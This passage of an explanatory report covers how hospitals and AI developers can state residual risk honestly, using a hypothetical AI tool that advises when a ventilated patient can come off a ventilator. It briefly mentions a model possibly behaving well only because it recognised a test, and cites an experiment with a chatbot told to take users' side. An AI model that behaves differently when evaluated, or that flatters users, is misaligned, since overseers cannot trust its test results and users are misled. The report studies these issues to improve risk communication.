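A more serious problem is that readers may notice a range without taking in its width. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, people's sense of how uncertain it was did not change significantly. The width matters a great deal for the ventilator tool because its range, "about 1 to 8 per 1,000", extends past the hospital's limit of 6. The hospital should therefore say outright that the true rate could be above the limit, and not expect readers to work this out from the range. Adding a word such as "estimated" or "around" would not solve the problem either, because in two of the experiments it did not make people think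 the number was any less certain.

These results apply most directly to uncertainty about a measured quantity. Kerr and colleagues call this direct uncertainty and distinguish it from indirect uncertainty about the quality of the underlying evidence. Much of the doubt about frontier models is indirect. For example, a developer may not know whether a model behaved well because it recognised the test, and a range around the test score would not express that doubt. The experiments on ranges don't show how people would react to it. The developer could at least name the test and what might be wrong with it, instead of adding a general remark that "some uncertainty remains".

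### One patient and the rate

A patient who hears "3 in 1,000" faces two kinds of uncertainty. Even if the hospital knew the rate exactly, nobody could tell whether this patient would be one of the three. Researchers call this aleatory uncertainty, from the Latin word for dice. The hospital also doesn't know the rate exactly. That is epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce. The statement can deal with them in separate sentences:

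> Out of every 1,000 adults treated with the help of this tool, we expect about 3 to be injured because the tube came out too early, and we cannot tell in advance who they will be. We have tested the tool on only 1,000 patients, so the true number could be from about 1 to 8.

The range from 1 to 8 is a 90 percent confidence interval. A patient doesn't need that term, but the hospital should record it in the safety case so that a reviewer can check the calculation. If a later trial with 10,000 patients found 30 injuries, the second sentence could give a range of about 2 to 4, while the first would stay the same. Merging the two sentences into "your risk is between 0.1 and 0.8 percent" would suggest that the range describes differences between patients.

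The same approach is harder to use for a catastrophe from a frontier model. The probability expresses how strongly somebody believes the catastrophe will happen, because there is no group of 1,000 similar models of which three cause a disaster. A developer can still give a range, but should state whose estimates it covers and what those people mainly disagreed about.

### Informing or persuading

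Blastland and colleagues (2020), in *Five Rules for Evidence Communication*, advise experts to inform people rather than persuade them. They also ask for balance, which means covering both harms and benefits without pretending that the evidence on each side is equally strong. For the ventilator tool, a balanced account would include the 40 patients who spent an extra day on the ventilator because the advice came late.

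When Freeman and colleagues asked members of the public how a national tool for telling people their COVID-19 risk should work, 63 percent leaned towards persuading people to change their behaviour. Of those, 61 percent wanted the tool to make people more cautious by showing that they could infect others. That reason doesn't apply to a patient on a ventilator, whose decision hardly affects anyone else's safety. A company also has a financial interest in reassuring people, which a public health agency usually lacks.

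Neutral wording is hard to achieve. In the same survey, people who saw a chart of how many patients would survive rated the likelihood of death at 2.55 on a seven-point scale, while people who read a text about how many would die rated it at 2.90. The two versions also differed in layout, so framing may not explain the whole gap. Giving both numbers, 3 injured and 997 not, adds only a few words and avoids having to choose a frame.

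Persuasion can change how people see AI risk. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Among attendees who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The survey had no comparison group, and it measured whether people changed their minds, not whether they understood the arguments better. A company's reassuring presentation might lower newcomers' estimates just as easily.

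### Studies of AI labels and risk cards

The experiments described above on likelihood words, number formats and numerical ranges did not use statements about AI. Recent studies of AI disclosures mostly measure other things, such as trust, usability and whether people follow a system's advice.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Participants saw either no label or one of three banners. The first identified the chatbot as AI, the second warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third added that this can harm relationships. The second and third banners lowered trust in the chatbot's moral character by a little under 0.2 standard deviations. But no label reliably made people less sure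 that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. The labels may still have a small benefit, but probably not one large enough to rely on.

Labels on the ventilator tool might work differently, because clinicians are judging a patient's breathing rather than their own conduct. But the experiment gives good reason not to treat a drop in trust as proof that a warning works. To find out whether a label protects patients, the hospital should measure how much wrong advice staff catch with and without the label.

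Labels that certify a system raise the opposite concern, that people will trust it more than it deserves. The evidence that labels increase trust in AI is mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study that found an increase and another that found none. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes a proposed explanation, that labels raise trust only in systems people don't already consider trustworthy.

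Bogucka and colleagues tested a one-page card that summarises an AI system's risks and benefits. Each of 235 participants used the card for one system and a full report for another, and wrote an email for or against each system. Two of the researchers scored the emails without knowing which format the writer had used, giving higher scores to clearer recommendations with more specific arguments. Members of the public scored 2.92 out of 5 with the card and 1.91 with the report, and finished about a minute sooner with the card. The scores did not measure whether writers knew how likely any harm was, so someone could score well with the card and still have the wrong idea of the risk.

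Length also matters for model cards, the documents developers write to describe a model's uses, performance and limitations. Bogucka and colleagues cite a study in which non-experts found longer cards harder to understand, though the short version slightly reduced their trust in the AI. Another experiment, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), asked people how likely they thought different generative AI failures were. It varied the scenario and whether the text described the failure, but did not compare risks stated in words with risks stated in numbers.

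Some people will ask a chatbot to summarise a long risk report instead of reading it. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models translated likelihood words into numbers much as people do, except that their answers were skewed by what the model already believed about the statement. A summary could therefore change the meaning of "low" without the reader noticing, and giving a number in the report leaves the chatbot less to interpret.

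The hospital could test its wording now, without waiting for better research. It could randomly give 200 former intensive care patients one of two versions of its statement, then ask them how many patients in 1,000 they would expect to be injured and whether the true rate might be above the limit. With 100 people in each group, the hospital would have a better than 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in correct answers from 50 to 70 percent.

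## Explaining residual risk to users, patients, boards and the public

A figure such as "3 in every 1,000 patients" can be clear without helping the reader. A nurse wants to know whether to trust an AI tool's advice tonight, a patient whether to agree to its use, and a hospital board whether to approve another trial. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, suggest using rules of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice to plan and judge explanations of AI safety.

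### Grice's rules of conversation

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, starts from the observation that people who talk to each other usually have some purpose in common. Under his cooperative principle, each speaker contributes what that purpose requires at that stage of the conversation. He spells this out in four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: Give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
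- Quality: Do not say what you believe is false or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: Be relevant.
- Manner: Be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Listeners normally assume that a speaker is following these maxims, so they infer more than the words literally mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example of a driver who is low on petrol and is told that there is a station around the corner. The driver will assume that the station is open, because the remark would otherwise be pointless. Grice called this kind of suggestion a conversational implicature. A speaker can cancel it by adding "but I don't know whether it is open".

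A company can mislead people using only true sentences. If it writes that its ventilator tool harmed no children in the trial, parents will assume that children took part, though none did. Adding "because we did not test it on children" would correct that assumption.

Sometimes a speaker cannot follow every maxim at once. Suppose a patient asks how often the tool is wrong for people of their ethnic background, and the hospital has not examined this. Any figure would go beyond its evidence, so the hospital has to give a less informative answer than the patient would like. It has to say "we don't know", preferably with a date by which it expects to find out.

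### Three conversations about a breathing tube

Kaas and Habli also use the example of an AI system that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator. They consider relevance the most important maxim for safety, because an answer that suits one listener may be useless to another. A developer might tell a colleague that a network is safe to deploy because its AUC is 0.94, and that might be enough for the colleague. AUC is the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen patient who is ready to come off the ventilator above one who is not. A clinician would need that definition and an explanation of how AUC bears on safety, since it does not measure how many patients are harmed.

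In one of Kaas and Habli's imagined conversations, a clinician asks which features of a patient the system uses. The developer answers that it mainly uses ones a clinician would expect, such as the level of sedation and the ventilator setting. Kaas and Habli judge this sufficient and warn that extra detail could be irrelevant. They make it optional to explain that each feature's importance is averaged over all the training data, so the features named may not be what drove the advice about a particular patient. But this matters on a ward, because a clinician who doesn't know it might wrongly assume that low sedation explains tonight's recommendation.

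They also suggest the developer could add that the system does not use age, gender or ethnicity. But when a regulator later asks why these are among the inputs, the developer explains that they were in the training data and the company left them in. The developer's analysis gives them near-zero importance. The regulator then asks whether a version without them would perform differently. The developer admits that nobody has trained one, but doubts that leaving them out would reduce bias.

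That admission is honest, and the doubt is reasonable, because other data can reveal a patient's age or ethnicity indirectly. But the regulator wanted to know about bias, and the importance of an input is a poor measure of it. Suppose the tool gives dangerous advice about 4 of 50 patients in a minority group and 16 of the other 950 patients. The total of 20 in 1,000 would satisfy the claim in the ventilator safety case, but the rate in the minority group would be almost five times the rate among the other patients. The developer should have given error rates for each group or admitted it had none.

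The conversation with the patient is the weakest. The patient asks how the clinician can be sure the system will be right. The clinician replies that such procedures always carry risks, that the machine only assists, and that its predictions are consistent with the clinician's own judgment. The clinician then expresses confidence that the system will be right about this patient. Kaas and Habli accept this as a relevant answer for someone without medical or technical training.

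It contains no error rate, and nobody has the evidence to promise a correct prediction for one particular patient, so by Grice's own maxim of quality the clinician should not have promised it. Agreement between the clinician and the machine is also weak support, because clinicians who have come to defer to a system will find that it agrees with them. A better reply would be hardly any longer:

> I can't be sure. When we tried it on 1,000 patients, 3 were injured because the tube came out too early. I'll test your breathing first, and if you struggle afterwards we can put the tube back.

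The clinician can offer the patient an error rate and let the patient decline it. Kaas and Habli intend these conversations to continue, and could fairly respond that some frightened patients don't want statistics and that a patient who does can ask for more. But a patient who has never heard of an error rate is unlikely to ask for one.

### Persuading and informing

Kaas and Habli consider an exchange good if it is "maximally efficient in persuading" the listener that the system is safe. This is hard to reconcile with Blastland and colleagues' advice to inform people rather than persuade them.

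In their defence, Kaas and Habli assume that the safety claim is true and that a safety case supports it, so giving people good reasons to believe the claim is a way of informing them. Grice also wanted his account to cover conversations in which people try to influence one another. But a developer can sincerely believe a false safety claim, and an efficient explanation would persuade people of it just as well.

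*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones, which covered benefits and harms, uncertainty and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings. In an experiment, 1,034 British adults read either a balanced or a persuasive text about a proposed nuclear power station. Readers rated the balanced text as more trustworthy (4.92 out of 7, compared with 4.70), but those who read the persuasive text were more willing to support the power station.

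The difference in trust was small, and nobody measured support beforehand, so it is unclear whether the persuasive text raised support or the balanced text lowered it. In a larger experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, trust and intention to get vaccinated did not differ significantly between the two versions. But in both experiments, people who already viewed the subject negatively trusted the balanced version more. A hospital that wants to reach patients who are wary of AI therefore has a practical reason to describe the drawbacks as well as the benefits.

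A better test of an explanation is whether it would lead the listener to refuse an unsafe tool as well as accept a safe one. The clinician in Kaas and Habli's example could have given the same answer about a tool that injured 30 patients in every 1,000.

### When the speaker wants approval

Grice's account fits best when the speakers share a goal and know that they do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. But a developer talking to a regulator wants approval, while the regulator wants to protect patients.

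Grice noted that two people mending a car can cooperate even if each plans to drive off and leave the other stranded. The developer and the regulator likewise share the immediate aim of completing the review. His maxims can also serve as a checklist for a sceptical listener. For example, a regulator who asks about bias but hears about the importance of inputs can notice that the answer is slightly off the point and ask again.

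This works only for failures that the listener can detect. Grice observed that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead, and the listener may have no way to tell from the conversation. For example, an official who heard Cruise's account of its crash had little reason to suspect that it left out the car dragging a pedestrian. Regulators therefore need data that could prove a developer wrong, and penalties for developers who mislead them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The ban needs to cover misleading statements as well as false ones because a true statement can still create a false belief.

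### Four statements from the same facts

Suppose the hospital is about to start its second trial of the ventilator tool. Only patients aged 18 to 69 will take part, and a second clinician will check every recommendation. The four statements below all use the same figures. The first trial had 3 injuries per 1,000 patients, though the true rate could be as high as 8, and the rate without the tool is about 6.

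For clinicians:

> Version 1.0 advises whether a patient is ready to come off the ventilator. Do not use it for anyone under 18, anyone aged 70 or over, or anyone recovering from heart surgery. In our first trial, early removal of the tube injured 3 of 1,000 patients. The true rate could be as high as 8 per 1,000, compared with about 6 per 1,000 without the tool. We do not know whether the tool makes more mistakes for some ethnic groups, or whether staff check it less carefully once they are used to it. Write down your own judgment before you look at the advice, and always run the breathing test. If you and the tool disagree, leave the tube in until the second clinician has seen the patient.

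For patients and their families:

> We would like to use a computer program to help decide when your breathing tube can come out. The program only gives advice. A clinician makes the decision and a second one checks it. When we tried the program with 1,000 patients, 3 were injured because the tube came out too early, and 997 were not. The true number could be as high as 8 in every 1,000. Without the program, it is about 6 in every 1,000, so we do not yet know whether the program makes this safer. Another 40 patients stayed on the ventilator about a day longer than they needed to. We do not use the program for people under 18, people aged 70 or over, or people recovering from heart surgery. Please tell us if any of these describes you. You can ask us not to use the program, and the rest of your care will stay the same.

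For the hospital board:

> We ask you to approve a second trial, limited to patients aged 18 to 69, in which a second clinician checks all advice. The first trial did not show that the tool meets our limit of 6 injuries per 1,000 patients. The observed rate was 3 per 1,000, but the true rate could be as high as 8. Our clinicians' rate, about 6, is also an estimate. The evidence is limited because it comes from one trial in one hospital. Two of the three injured patients were 70 or over, so nobody should use the tool for that age group. The tool is also unsuitable for children and heart surgery patients. We have not examined differences between ethnic groups or whether an intruder could alter the data. You can approve the trial, refuse it, or ask us to answer those two questions first. If you approve it, the medical director will stop it at the second injury.

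For the public:

> This hospital is testing a computer program that advises staff when a patient can come off a ventilator. In our first trial, early removal of the breathing tube injured 3 of 1,000 patients. The true number could be as high as 8 in 1,000. When staff work without the program, it is about 6 in 1,000. We do not yet know whether patients are safer with the program or without it. We do not use the program for children, people aged 70 or over, or people recovering from heart surgery. Other hospitals should not rely on our results. You can read a longer summary on our website, send us questions, or report a problem with your own or a relative's care. We will publish the results of the next trial whatever they are.

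Patients on ventilators are often sedated, so a relative will often read the patient version. It says that the program only gives advice, because some readers will imagine a machine pulling out the tube. Blastland and colleagues also recommend correcting likely misunderstandings in advance.

The hospital left out the finding that only one injury occurred among 833 patients under 70, because it had chosen that age group after seeing the results.

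The board's statement also includes a judgment of how strong the evidence is. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reports some consensus among risk researchers that a probability is more informative when it comes with an assessment of the strength of the knowledge behind it. For example, a board has more reason to rely on an estimate of 3 in 1,000 if it comes from fifty hospitals rather than one.

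Any short statement simplifies. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is true enough for the decision at hand. "As high as 8" is one, because 8 is the upper bound at 95 percent confidence and the true rate could be higher. A patient choosing whether to accept the tool probably doesn't need that detail. A statement that left out the age limit would not be true enough for anyone, because a clinician might then use the tool for a 75-year-old.

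### A bad version

The hospital's press office might prefer something like this:

> Our advanced AI, with an AUC of 0.94, is 99.7% safe and halves the risk of injury. It harmed no children in our trial. As with any procedure, some risk remains, but a clinician is always in control.

Only the claims of safety and of a halved risk go beyond the evidence. The rest could all be true.

| Words | Fault | Maxim |
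|---|---|---|
| "AUC of 0.94" | Few readers know the term, and it does not give the number of injuries | Manner |
| "99.7% safe" | The figure covers one kind of injury in one trial and ignores the patients who waited an extra day | Quality |
| "halves the risk" | The trial cannot rule out a higher rate than clinicians have without the tool | Quality |
| "harmed no children" | No children took part, but readers will assume that some did | Relation |
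| "some risk remains" | This is true of every procedure, so it tells the reader nothing about this one | Quantity |
| "always in control" | Staff missed 9 of 50 pieces of wrong advice in drills | Quantity |

The most serious faults are omissions, which are harder to mark. A reader would not learn from the statement that the true rate could be 8, that the tool is unsuitable for older patients, or that anyone can ask for care without it. Deleting false sentences would not fix these omissions, so it is better to list what the reader has to decide first and then check that the statement covers it.

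### Where readers find such statements

Most readers will find these facts in a longer document, such as the instructions for use that a device company supplies or the system card that a frontier developer usually publishes with a new model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a system card as a description of an AI system's properties and risks, and notes that people often use the older term "model card" for the same kind of document. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, distinguishes system cards, which accompany a single release, from Anthropic's risk reports, which cover several models and their safeguards.

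| Document | Main readers | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | The hospital and its staff | The argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and what to tell patients |
| System card | Developers, researchers and journalists | The setting in which people will use the model, and how often harm occurs there |
| Risk report | Reviewers, regulators and researchers | Sensitive evidence, and advice for ordinary users |
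| Public summary | Anyone | Test methods, open doubts and the reasoning behind the conclusion |

Model cards often leave out safety information, and the safety sections they do include may not be much use. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found technical categories of information in more than 90 percent, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections frequently rely on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", without describing the test methods, the failures the developer saw or the conditions in which safety gets worse. Such a disclaimer could apply to any model, so it does not help readers choose between them.

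*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that most system cards concentrate on the model and omit the controls around it, such as login restrictions, logging and usage limits. A card like this for the ventilator tool would describe the network in detail but leave out the breathing test. The gap matters most to companies that build products on a frontier model. Barrett and colleagues point out that these companies could use a safety case for the model as part of their own, but frontier developers do not currently supply one.

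Short public summaries may give readers a conclusion without the evidence behind it. Samadi warns of this problem in system cards, which are longer. The hospital can reduce it by giving each statement a date and version number and linking to the longer document with the evidence. The figures given to different audiences must also match. If the board reads "could be as high as 8" and the public reads only "3", a journalist who sees both will reasonably conclude that the hospital hid something. Bogucka and colleagues' card also lists channels for reporting problems, which would be worth including in every statement for patients.

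### Saying that something is missing

Some information should stay out of public documents. For example, a developer that tests whether a model can help build a biological weapon should not publish the model's best answers. But the document should say that something has been left out, because readers can't allow for a gap they don't know about.

Grice distinguished between quietly violating a maxim of conversation and openly opting out of it. His example of opting out is "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed." The listener learns less than they wanted but isn't misled. Similarly, a black bar in a published report shows readers that something was withheld, whereas rewriting the paragraph to hide the gap is a quiet violation.

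California law lets a frontier developer redact its required publications to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the full text for five years, so someone can later check whether the description was honest.

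As well as showing whether the missing material makes the risk look higher or lower, a good notice should state who has read it. For the ventilator tool, it might read:

> At the company's request, we have left out how the software detects old sedation data, because competitors could copy the method. Our independent safety auditor has read the full description. Leaving this out does not change the injury figures in this statement.

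An organisation must not claim to be withholding information that it doesn't have. The hospital has not examined whether an intruder could alter the monitor data. If it wrote that it could not discuss this for security reasons, readers would assume that somebody had investigated and was keeping the findings secret.

### Checking that readers understood

Davies and Gallagher (2025), lawyers who advise on regulation, note in *Communicating risk* that people overestimate how well they understand one another, and urge specialists to use plain English with company boards. Directors cannot manage a risk they do not understand, and after an accident they may have to explain their decisions to a jury with no specialist knowledge.

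Asking "Do you understand?" achieves little, because most people will say yes. Clinicians often use teach-back instead, asking patients to explain the matter in their own words. A nurse might say, "I want to check that I explained this properly. What will you tell your family about the program?" This wording makes the nurse responsible for any failure to explain. If the patient answers that the program is safer than the doctors, the nurse has found the most likely misunderstanding, because patients can see that 3 is smaller than 6 and easily forget the 8.

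The hospital should also test each draft on readers before using it. If 1 reader in 10 misunderstands a draft, testing it on 5 people gives only a 41 percent chance of finding at least one who does, while testing it on 20 gives an 88 percent chance. When several readers make the same mistake, the hospital should rewrite the sentence rather than add a glossary. For the public version, it could ask someone outside the project to write a headline based on the draft. A headline such as "AI halves ventilator injuries" would show that the draft isn't ready.

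Clinicians' actions are better evidence of their understanding than what they can recite. A trainer can present three patients, one of them aged 74, and ask which ones the tool may be used for. Drills in which the screen wrongly shows a patient as ready can then test whether staff still run the breathing test.

A board needs a more demanding check because it decides on behalf of other people. Directors used to be able to assume that whoever wrote a detailed safety case understood it. Barrett and colleagues worry that this is no longer a safe assumption, since AI can produce a coherent document that nobody has thought through and companies are under pressure to decide quickly. They propose that each decision-maker make an explicit claim to understand enough for the decision, and support it by showing five abilities. For the ventilator trial, the questions might be:

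| Ability | Question for a board member | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Why are we running another trial when the first found only 3 injuries? | The true rate could still be above our limit of 6 |
| Reason | The tool gives 20 dangerous recommendations per 1,000 patients. What if staff miss 2 in 5? | There would be 8 injuries, which is over the limit |
| Predict | Suppose the true rate is 3 per 1,000 and the trial has 250 patients. Could we still have to stop it? | Yes, there is about a 1 in 6 chance of a second injury |
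| Challenge | What is the best reason to refuse? | Nobody has checked whether the tool is worse for some ethnic groups |
| Revise | What would change your mind after approval? | A new software version, or staff missing more wrong advice in drills |

Barrett and colleagues designed tests of this kind for an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code, but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers. Nobody knows whether people who pass the tests make better decisions. A director could also memorize the answers, so the chair should change the numbers and ask follow-up questions.

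They also want decision-makers to record what they do not understand and whether it matters. A director might write, "I cannot follow how the company calculated the upper bound, but our statistician has checked it." The director can reasonably delegate that. But if the director writes, "I do not know what happens when the tool and the clinician disagree," the board should postpone the vote until someone has explained it.
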